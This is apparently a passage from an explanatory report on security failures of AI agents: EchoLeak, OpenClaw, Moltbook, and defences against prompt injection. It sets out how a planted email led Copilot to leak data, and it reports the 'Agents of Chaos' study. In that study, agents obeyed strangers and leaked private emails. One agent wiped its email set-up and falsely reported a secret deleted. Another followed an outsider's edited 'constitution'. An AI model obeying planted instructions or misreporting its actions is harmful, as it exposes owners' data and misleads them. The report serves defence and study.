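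Arcade.dev, which sells authorization tools for agents, blames the stored tokens and rules out prompt injection or a fault in an AI model. That explanation suits its business, but both companies' accounts support it. Unlike in the Drift breach, the access at Vercel was granted by one employee, who was using a product the company had never bought, so a list of approved suppliers would not have included it. The intruder also went further than the Drift thief did at Cloudflare, where the theft stayed inside Salesforce. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said publicly that he strongly suspected AI had sped up the attackers. He cited their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems, but skilled people might have had both without AI.

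The breach of Klue, a market research platform, resembled the Drift case even more closely. Klue noticed unauthorised activity on 12 June 2026, and the intruder reached the sales data of customers including the security companies Huntress and Tanium, according to Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*. By 22 June, at least five security companies had confirmed they were affected, according to Poireault's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (2026). Tanium had already lost data through Drift, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*. Awareness of the problem is clearly not enough if a security company can suffer the same kind of theft twice in a year. SC Media attributes both campaigns to a criminal group called ShinyHunters, but Google and Cloudflare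 each track the Drift thief under its own label, so it is unclear whether the same people were responsible.

Thieves have also begun to look for credentials to AI models. In October 2026 the makers of OpenCode, an AI coding tool, disclosed a breach that may have exposed 1.4% of users' keys for services such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that hackers collect such tokens for "LLM-jacking", or running AI models at someone else's expense. A thief can use a stolen model key immediately, without having to search through support cases for something valuable as the Drift thief did, and the key's owner may not notice the theft until the bill arrives.

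## A hijacked office assistant: EchoLeak and prompt injection

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, could have let an outsider obtain a company's internal data just by sending an email, whereas the Drift thief had to steal tokens before reading any records. All the logins would have been genuine, and the assistant would have used only access it legitimately had. The case is therefore much better evidence than Drift that agents bring new risks. Microsoft fixed the flaw before it became public in June 2025, and neither Microsoft nor the researchers who found it know of any victim.

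### From an email to a leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's own material. When an employee asks about a project, a search program looks through the emails, files and chats that the employee can open, and adds relevant passages to the text sent to the model. Some of those emails come from strangers. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, exploited this.

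An attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the assistant. The employee doesn't have to open it. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and its search retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the planted instructions to put the most sensitive information it has received into a web address belonging to the attacker. When the answer appears on the screen, the employee's browser automatically contacts that address, much as it would to load a picture, and sends the data to the attacker. Microsoft had several safeguards against this, including a filter for planted instructions and another for outside links, but the researchers got past all of them.

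Security specialists call this a *zero-click* attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The employee did have to ask a question that brought up the email, so the attacker could not choose the moment or the documents. An answer could leak only text the model had been given, such as the earlier conversation and the passages from the search. If a finance director had just asked about an unannounced merger, the answer could have leaked details of it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

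Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft made some repairs by April and completed the fix in May, according to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's own servers. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations, which makes it safer but gives it less information to work with. Ravia knew of no setting that would have protected customers before the fix. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss put it slightly differently, saying that the default settings left most organisations exposed (Windows Central, *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*). This suggests that less common settings might have helped.

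Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft ran the service and was in the best position to check, though it also had an interest in saying so. Aim, which had some interest in a more dramatic story, knew of no affected customer either. A customer would have had trouble noticing an attack, because the planted text could keep Copilot from citing the email.

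Researchers later demonstrated a flaw similar to EchoLeak, called Shadowleak, in which a planted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a user's Gmail inbox and send out what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The data left from the research service's side rather than the user's computer, so a company watching its own network might not have seen the leak.

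### The confused deputy

Copilot was allowed to read the documents because it was working for an employee who could open them. The sender of the email was not, but could reach them through Copilot. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged one to open files for it, an old trick in computing.

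Excessive access is only part of the permissions problem here. Narrower access would have reduced the possible loss, but an assistant that cannot open an employee's documents cannot answer questions about them. A separate account for Copilot and short-lived tokens would not have helped. The permissions did not control what Copilot did with a document after reading it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it anywhere. They also distinguish information that may influence a decision from a source with the authority to make one. The refund agent can learn from a complaint that a kettle arrived cracked, but the complaint should not be able to raise the refund limit.

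One classical remedy is to attach authority to each request, so that a program cannot use all its permissions for anyone who asks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual tool, a *capability*, which is an unforgeable token that identifies one object and the rights to it. An outsider's email would carry no capability for internal documents. Capabilities are hard to apply to an agent because the model receives the email and the employee's question as one text. When the model then requests a document, nobody can be certain which part of the text prompted the request.

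### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any search or tool results as a single sequence of words and word fragments, and it calculates what should come next from all of it. Developers can mark where an email begins and ends and train the model to ignore instructions between the marks. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and the training only makes the model more likely to ignore those instructions, without guaranteeing that it will.

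Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Websites put visitors' text directly into database commands, so an attacker could type something that the database then executed. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command first and supplying the visitor's text separately, so that the database always treats the text as a value. Narisetty and colleagues explain that this solution does not carry over to AI agents because English, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates commands from values. "Please send the March figures to the accountant" may be an instruction for the agent or just part of a message it has to summarise. They cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither careful prompting nor further training reliably makes models separate instructions from other text.

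Even a perfect separation would not be enough, because people want agents to act on what they read. If someone asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting request to the calendar, the agent has to let the email influence it in that way and reject any other influence from the email.

Planted text can arrive through web pages, shared documents and tool results as well as email, according to Microsoft (2025), which warns that images, audio and video can also contain instructions. The risk therefore extends to add-ons for personal agents and to robots that respond to speech.

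### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The software developer Simon Willison warns that an agent can leak data when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Willison (2025) applied this rule of thumb to EchoLeak and noted that he had seen the same kind of attack on a dozen other products.

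The kettle shop's refund agent already has the first two. If it also writes replies, it has all three, and a planted sentence could lead it to send other customers' addresses to a stranger.

The shop cannot remove the untrusted content, because the agent has to read complaints. Limiting the agent to the complaining customer's own orders would cut off its access to most of the private data, with very little effect on its usefulness. The shop could also prevent the agent from sending private data out by restricting it to a few prewritten replies, but then a customer with an unusual question would get a useless answer.

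Ways for data to leak are easy to overlook. Copilot could not send emails by itself, but its answers could still carry data to an outsider. Microsoft points out that even an agent's decision whether to use a particular tool can leak information if an attacker can observe it, although only one yes-or-no answer at a time.

The rule covers data theft, but an agent that lacks one of the three ingredients can still do other harm. For instance, it can issue an undeserved refund without access to private data, so the shop still needs its £50 limit.

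### Training models to resist

AI companies train their models to ignore planted instructions by exposing them to many injection attempts and rewarding them for carrying on with their task. A model trained on a fixed collection of attempts may learn to resist those and remain vulnerable to others. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI addressed this by training a separate model, also called GPT-Red, to invent new attempts. GPT-Red and the models it attacked had to keep improving in response to each other. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when an injection succeeded, and rewarded the other models for resisting it and completing their original task, so they could not get the reward by refusing to do anything.

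GPT-Red found more successful prompt injections than human testers had in the same scenarios. It also manipulated an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts in scenarios not used in training, even without the extra safeguards in OpenAI's products. On some harder collections of attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6's rate of resisting attacks ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The training took a lot of computing power. GPT-Red alone used about as much as the corresponding stage of training for one of OpenAI's recent main models. Such training can also make a model less useful. Narisetty and colleagues report that two earlier training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, failed against attackers who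 adapted to them and also made the models worse at their tasks under attack.

Anthropic has published even better figures for its Opus 5 model. Attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more in resistance to prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety. The browser result is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a small weakness. If attacks really succeeded in 2% of such scenarios, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no successes in 129.

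Small success rates matter because attackers can try again. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Participants usually also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final answer, which is often the only part a user reads. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

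If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure can be higher. Narisetty and colleagues cite a separate test of Opus 4.5 on coding tasks in which the success rate rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63% after 100. An attacker can also email the same message to 10,000 companies and needs only a few of their agents to follow it.

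The strongest attack results of 2026 come from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The study used 16 AI agents, divided into eight teams, to attack seven models in 100 scenarios. The agents exchanged notes and studied each other's best attempts. They hijacked Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, in 13 scenarios with 150 attempts per scenario and in 34 with up to 320. Three models with freely downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted the attacks in only one scenario.

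These results depended heavily on the attacker. Within 150 attempts, agents running on other models hijacked Gemini 4 Argon in 0% to about 3% of scenarios, compared with 13% for agents running on Argon itself. One of the weaker attackers reached 8% when it could also read Argon's reasoning. A perfect score may therefore owe more to a weak attacker than to the model's security. But the study probably overstates the danger to someone using Gemini through Google's products. The researchers switched off the safeguards outside the model and planted instructions for harmless actions, such as recording a pulse rate, which a model has less reason to refuse than a bank transfer.

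### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter is usually a separate, smaller model that checks incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, was trained on known attacks in several languages and can alert a company's security staff. A company can add a filter without changing its agent, but the filter has to recognise malicious text among millions of ordinary messages, and the one protecting Copilot did not recognise the EchoLeak email.

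A filter that catches more attacks may also block more legitimate work. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without the filter and never with it. But with the filter, the agent completed only 54.4% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, down from 89.5%. At the kettle shop, a similar drop would mean the agent failed on about four in every ten complaints it used to handle correctly. Attacks that adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had without it.

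Many earlier defences also looked good because their developers had tested them only against fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported almost no successful injections, but Narisetty and colleagues report that the success rate of the adaptive attacks exceeded 90% for most of the 12. The 12 included filters, training methods and Microsoft's *Spotlighting*, which marks or encodes outside text so that the model can recognise it.

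Filters and training still stop many attacks, and an agent that faces only crude ones may need little else. But these defences are *probabilistic*, meaning they only make an attack less likely to succeed. Where possible, Microsoft prefers *deterministic* defences, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Deterministic defences use ordinary software to control what happens if the model follows a planted instruction. In CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model turns the user's request into a short, fixed program before the agent reads any outside text. To handle a complaint asking for a refund, for example, the program might look up the sender's order, check its date and pay no more than £50. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the complaint and extracts details such as the order number.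 The software that runs the program labels every piece of data with its origin and who may see it, and checks the labels before each action. A sentence planted in the complaint can still corrupt the order number, but it cannot add a step to the program, such as sending the customer list to a stranger.

The standard test for such designs is AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in areas such as banking and office work, with instructions planted in some of the material the agent reads. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for one without it, and none of the injections CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. The models had to process and produce nearly three times as much text, which makes the agent slower and more expensive. A company would also have to rebuild its agent around CaMeL.

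Progent is easier to add because it sits between an existing agent and its tools. Before each action, a program checks the tool and the details of the action against rules, such as one that allows a refund only on a particular order. A model writes the rules from the user's request and can revise them during the job. Progent's developers reported that it reduced the success rate of injections on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

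Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a company that builds security tools of this type, tested Progent independently with a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of injections from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack the researchers wrote to target the model that revises the rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They caution that this was one handwritten attack on one weak agent, and that the attack may have been poor. Progent had much larger drawbacks than CaMeL. The agent completed only 27.1% of its tasks with Progent, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

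Other designs try to give an agent only the permissions that its current task needs. Zhou and Zhang survey several of them:

- **MiniScope** works out which permissions a proposed plan requires and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. It can be only as precise as the categories of permission available to it.
- **Conseca** derives its rules from information that the designers have marked as trusted, so a stranger's email should not be able to influence them. It fails if someone marks the wrong source as trusted.
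- **ToolFence** checks where sensitive details came from, such as the account number for a payment, and whether the agent is staying within a budget.

Zhou and Zhang argue that tests of such systems should examine what an agent could have done as well as what it did. An agent that ignored a planted instruction but could have emptied the shop's account would pass a test that looked only at its behaviour.

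Clear instructions from the user also help to limit an agent. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash agent succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action most open, but 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. "Deal with my bills" is riskier than "pay this bill from this account" because a planted instruction can more easily pass for part of a vague task.

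None of these designs blocks every route by which data can leak. In EchoLeak, the data left through the answer on the screen, so a checkpoint that examined only the agent's tool use would probably have missed it. CaMeL's developers found two indirect ways to leak data from their own system. The designs also do little against planted text that only produces a misleading summary.

They are weakest when a stranger's message has to trigger the action, as with the refund agent. CaMeL can stop a complaint from diverting the agent to another task, but it cannot tell whether the kettle is really cracked. A company can ask a person to approve such actions. Copilot in Outlook, for example, drafts emails but leaves the user to send them. Narisetty and colleagues warn that attackers can then target the person, who may also tire of approving requests. They consider this the deepest open problem in the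 field. For the shop, however, it is partly the old problem of dishonest customers, and a £50 limit and occasional requests for a photograph may be good enough.

### Whether anyone can solve it

The laboratories have reported large improvements in 2026, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not regard the problem as solved. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In July 2026, after training GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI still described robustness as "far from solved". Kurakin and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in November and advised against relying on the model's training alone. Microsoft advises organisations to assume that injections will happen and to design systems that limit the damage. Anthropic's results are the most encouraging, but it also uses separate safeguards around the model in its Chrome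 extension.

Programmers can rule out SQL injection by writing a program correctly, but no AI laboratory can guarantee that a model that reads strangers' emails is safe from prompt injection. Email providers never eliminated junk mail, but they made it rare enough for most people to live with. Prompt injection could become similarly rare. That would be good enough for agents that can do little damage, but not for an agent with access to a company's payroll, because one successful attack could cost more than the agent had ever saved.

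It is also unclear whether defenders will stay ahead. Wallace and colleagues hope that each more resistant model will help train a stronger attacker, which will then help train the next model. But criminals can use better models too, and Kurakin and colleagues found that these models are better at writing injections.

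## A personal agent with wide access: OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people install on their own computers. Each owner decides what it can reach, which add-ons to trust and when to update, so nobody can repair a flaw for all users at once. Microsoft could do that with EchoLeak because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Within weeks of OpenClaw suddenly becoming popular in January 2026, people had connected it to their email, messages and the *command line*, where typed commands control the computer directly.

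The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 and was calling it Clawdbot by January. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to the name on trademark grounds, so he changed it to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw three days later. *Agents Unleashed* reports that a post on a discussion site for programmers had just made the project famous. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), the project gained over 85,000 stars on GitHub in about a week. A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can add with one click. By 15 February the total was 196,000, according to Willison (2026).

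### What it does and what it can reach

The owner writes to OpenClaw through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a program on the owner's computer, the *gateway*, combines the message with the chat history and a list of permitted tools, and sends everything to an AI model. The model can then write code and run programs on that computer. Owners use the agent to answer email, manage calendars and check in for flights, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*.

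It can also act without receiving a message. By default, the gateway starts the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, and the owner sees no message if nothing needs attention (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agent can edit its own memory and standing instructions, which are text files.

On a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default reach every local file, credential and service. Aikido's *Why trying to secure OpenClaw is ridiculous* describes this as giving an AI assistant the same permissions as its user. This violates the principle of least privilege and makes the agent's actions hard to distinguish from its owner's in other services' logs.

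### How many people use it

There is no reliable count of OpenClaw users. AISLE, a security company, wrote in February that "millions of people" were running it, but this is hard to check because anyone can copy open-source software without registering. The project later passed 300,000 stars on GitHub, according to flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Threat*. Many of the people who starred it may never have installed it, and some users have probably never visited GitHub.

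The project is still active. Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026 with code from 933 contributors, according to *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026). It is easier to install and lets several people share a session with one agent. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and leads a team there, while a foundation looks after OpenClaw. Other companies, including the Chinese technology firm Tencent, have built services on it.

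### Exposed installations, malicious add-ons and flawed code

Some owners set up the gateway so that anyone on the internet could reach it. Within weeks, researchers had reported tens of thousands of exposed installations leaking credentials, according to Aikido. People have made the same mistake with databases and security cameras, but it is more serious here because a stranger who gains control of the gateway may get everything the agent can reach.

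The add-ons are called *skills*. Each is a folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent follows to do a particular job. Owners can download skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* reports that security researchers found 341 malicious skills there, and that the number had passed 800 by February, or roughly 20% of the marketplace. These figures don't measure how many people installed the skills. Cisco researchers tested one third-party skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge.

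The campaign mainly targeted credentials, much as the Drift thief had. OpenClaw kept all of an owner's keys in one unencrypted file that every skill could read, so a weather skill could have taken the key to the owner's email. Auth0, which sells login and authorization services, argues that encrypting the file would not solve this. That seems right, since a program that can decrypt a key to use it can also steal it. Auth0 prefers delegation, which here would mean giving each skill only the authority its job requires.

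The marketplace has since become stricter. Steinberger reported on OpenClaw's blog in the spring that the team had closed more than 700 moderation cases in a month. About 460 of them were appeals over skills that the automatic scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. The scanner has also missed some malicious skills. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers found more of them in June, including two that installed programs for stealing information from Macs.

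OpenClaw's own code had flaws too. By mid-February the project had disclosed 73. AISLE had found 15 of these with an AI system built to search for them. By 30 April the project had received 1,309 reports, about 12 a day since 10 January. Steinberger writes that it published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, it rejected 95.

Many of the rejected reports were probably worthless, as Steinberger says, but the project applied its own definition of a flaw. His examples of invalid complaints are "plugins execute code" and "if I already have the token I can do bad things". These are real dangers even though they aren't programming errors, and the second is how the thief robbed Drift's customers. The 535 published reports therefore measure how often the software departed from its design, but not whether the design is safe.

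An outside audit in 2026 gave a more reassuring picture of the code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, and that the project fixed all those that required action. The audit was part of an OpenAI programme, and OpenAI employs Steinberger, but the number of flaws reported suggests the audit was not a whitewash. Several flaws arose because the software checked permissions only at the start of a job, so a task already under way could keep access that its owner had revoked. The Australian guidance on agents describes the same fault in its hypothetical case about support tickets.

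### The "Agents of Chaos" study

Shapira and colleagues studied how OpenClaw agents behave when people other than their owners can talk to them. They set up six agents, four running on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that kept it away from the researchers' own files. Each agent also had memory files, an email account and access to the group-chat service Discord. The team let the agents use their tools without restriction and run any command. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

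Agents on both models often obeyed people who were not their owners, running commands and handing over files for almost anyone whose request did not look openly harmful. One researcher pretended to be in a hurry, and an agent gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number when asked directly, but disclosed it, along with bank details, when the same person asked for the text of the email that contained it.

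The agents also could not reliably recognise their owners. When a researcher adopted the owner's display name in an existing conversation, the agent detected that the underlying account was different. But in a new private conversation, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave the impostor administrative access. Requiring a password would have been safer than relying on the model's judgement.

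One outsider gained more lasting control by persuading an agent to adopt a "constitution", a shared document that he could still edit. Because the agent had agreed to keep consulting the document, his edits worked as prompt injection. The agent later followed rules he had added, removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

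Other failures involved poor judgement or false reports. A non-owner asked one agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent lacked a tool for this and wiped its local email set-up instead. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. A non-owner also told this agent and another to respond to each other's messages, and they kept going for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, so the bill was small, but nothing in the arrangement would have stopped a more expensive exchange.

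The agents also resisted some attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations on a message disguised as a system command, and another refused to alter stored emails. Two agents correctly dismissed an email from someone claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. However, they checked the claim by asking through the account that had supposedly been taken over.

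One clear example is enough to show that a failure is possible, but a study of this size cannot show how often it occurs, and Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate this. They did not record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Several people had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The study also does not allow a fair comparison of the two models, because the testers did not give every agent the same requests. Its results are strong evidence against relying on a model to decide whom to obey, but weak evidence about the risk to a typical owner who is the only person chatting with the agent.

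Steinberger objects that the researchers gave the agents broad powers and turned off protections, then presented the results as what ordinary users would get. He writes that OpenClaw is for "one trusted person per agent", and that anyone who shares an agent with untrusted people also gives them the agent's access. He recommends separate agents and credentials for groups that do not trust each other.

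His objection to the chat server is fair, since few people let 20 strangers give orders to their assistant, but his objection to the settings is less convincing. The study's agents had powers that a careful owner would not grant, but unlike a normal home installation, they could not reach anyone's personal computer. Even in version 2.0, OpenClaw's *sandbox*, which confines the programs an agent runs, is off by default. The rule of one trusted person also offers little protection once the agent reads email, because strangers can write to it. The project itself has moved beyond that rule, since version 2.0 is meant to let families and teams share sessions, but it does not separate the participants' access to files or networks.

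### Bans and approved versions

An employee can install OpenClaw on a work laptop in an afternoon, without a purchase that would alert the employer. The company may then have an agent on its network that uses the employee's access but is missing from its inventories. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, considers the software very useful but a major security challenge. It is unclear how many employees install it this way, because those who do have a reason not to report it.

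By February 2026 Meta and other AI companies had limited the use of OpenClaw, according to Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026). In March the Chinese authorities restricted it at banks, state companies and government agencies, citing the danger of leaks and deleted data. Meanwhile, several Chinese local governments were announcing support for businesses built on it. The two policies are compatible, since a tool too risky for a bank's office computers may still be worth developing elsewhere.

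Others tried to make OpenClaw safe enough to allow. Singapore's IMDA, the government agency for media and digital technology, published advice on experimenting with it safely. The agency warns that OpenClaw has limited built-in security controls and that users must be ready to add their own, such as narrow access and continuous monitoring. The chipmaker Nvidia developed a more secure version called NemoClaw. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May his company was testing ClawPilot, its own product based on OpenClaw.

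An approved version can still be unsafe. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes automated attacks on OpenClaw and similar agents, including NemoClaw. OpenClaw was vulnerable to a broad range of harms, while the versions designed for security did better overall but were still very vulnerable to particular harms. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), which covers five other versions, suggests that these weaknesses arise because both the models and the software around them focus on fulfilling a request and often fail to detect when an innocent-looking step is part of an attack.

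Opponents of bans argue that blocking OpenClaw only leads employees to use it in secret. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, a guide for security chiefs, suggests that employees may adopt it whether or not their employer approves, and recommends helping them do so safely. Some employees will surely ignore a ban, but the argument holds only if a ban leaves a company with more dangerous use than permission would, and there is little evidence of that. OpenClaw kept gaining users' attention after the restrictions of February and March, but its worldwide popularity doesn't show what happened in the workplaces that imposed them.

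The Vercel breach suggests that blocking can work, since a stricter setting would apparently have stopped the employee from connecting an unapproved agent to a work account. A company that manages its laptops can also stop unknown programs from running on them. A determined employee could still forward documents to an agent at home, which is worse for oversight because the employer would see none of it. But fewer people are likely to do this, since it takes more effort and is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

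The argument is much stronger against an unenforced ban. If a company forbids OpenClaw but cannot detect it, cautious employees will stop using it, but careless ones will keep using it without mentioning it. For most companies, a technical block with an approved alternative looks like the best choice. A bank may reasonably decide to block OpenClaw without offering an alternative for now.

### The case for OpenClaw

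People took these risks because they found the agent useful. Federico Viticci, who edits the technology site MacStories, called it "the most fun and productive experience I've had with AI in a while", according to Scientific American. Even Aikido, which is scornful of the agent, acknowledges that people have used it to clear thousands of emails in days and to run whole businesses from a chat app. Much of this usefulness comes from the agent's wide access. An assistant that has to ask permission to open each file is safer, but its owner may soon go back to doing the work alone.

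Defenders also point out that OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine and does not tie the owner to one company. This gives owners control, including the ability to unplug the computer. They get less privacy than they might expect, because most use a model on someone else's servers, and the gateway sends that model the text it works on. Owners with good enough hardware can avoid this by running a model locally. The choice of model provider can also affect the agent's work. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent using Kimi K2.5 repeatedly stopped with an unexplained error when asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of a Hong Kong publisher.

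Anyone can inspect OpenClaw's code, and Steinberger argues that this made it safer more quickly. The record partly supports him. AISLE could search for flaws and propose repairs without an invitation, and the public can follow what the project fixed. But AISLE also noted in February that very few people were auditing the code, and owners benefit from a repair only after they install the new version. Before version 2.0, the project had issued 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days, so few owners can have read the changes in each.

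Rudolph's examples show how much the risk depends on the job. In one, the agent watches an inbox for messages from a child's school and alerts the parent on Telegram. In the other, the owner's brother texts to ask which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the agent searches the owner's email for the receipt and replies to the brother with the answer. The second job combines private data, text from other people and a way to send data out. The first only requires sending messages to the owner, so a cautious parent could limit the agent to reading one mailbox and writing to one chat. With the default access, however, the agent can also open every file on the computer.

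## An AI-written app that exposed its users' keys: Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents post and comment, while people are only supposed to read. Matt Schlicht, who runs the software company Octane AI, launched it on 28 January 2026, and many OpenClaw owners signed up their agents. Schlicht said that AI had written all the code. Within days, outsiders found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. People can now publish an app without being able to check its code, though companies left databases open long before they had coding assistants.

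### What the database exposed

The security company Wiz and a researcher named Jameson O'Reilly discovered the problem independently, and 404 Media reported it while the site was at the height of its fame. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* says that the company's researchers needed only minutes and started by browsing the site like ordinary visitors. The database contained about 4.75 million records, including:

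- access keys for 1.5 million agents, each of which let its holder act as that agent on Moltbook
- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services.

CTech's *Wiz finds major flaw in Moltbook* mentions the addresses of only about 6,000 owners. The two figures are probably compatible, because a separate list held 29,631 addresses of people who had signed up for a future Moltbook product.

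About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The true average was probably lower, because Moltbook did not limit registrations and Wiz's Gal Nagli had created more than 400,000 of the accounts himself, according to Neowin, or about 500,000, according to The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All?*. Without his accounts, the average would have been about 60. Many of the remaining agents may have done very little, since *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts. People could also post while posing as agents, and the site had no way to detect this.

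Wiz first contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap by 01:00 the next day. That was fast, but it took four attempts. The first repair protected the agents' keys and the second protected the private messages. Wiz then found that strangers could still rewrite any post. After a third repair, Wiz found more open lists, including the one with 29,631 addresses.

Closing the database did not cancel any keys that someone had already copied. In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare*, O'Reilly said he assumed that Moltbook had not replaced them, because new keys would have locked out every agent whose owner had left no contact details. By another account, the site went offline briefly and reset all the keys.

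### What an intruder could have done

A Moltbook key let an intruder post in an agent's name, but it did not give access to the owner's computer or mailbox. O'Reilly gave the example of a cryptocurrency scam that seemed to come from the agent of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. An intruder could also have claimed any of the roughly 1.47 million agents whose owners had not yet verified them.

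The greater danger was prompt injection. Agents read posts on Moltbook, including their own earlier ones, so an intruder could have planted instructions in an agent's history for it to read on its next visit. Until the third repair, the intruder did not need a key, because anyone could edit a post that thousands of agents might read. An OpenClaw agent with the default access could have followed the instructions and sent its owner's files to a stranger. Nobody knows how many agents would have followed such instructions.

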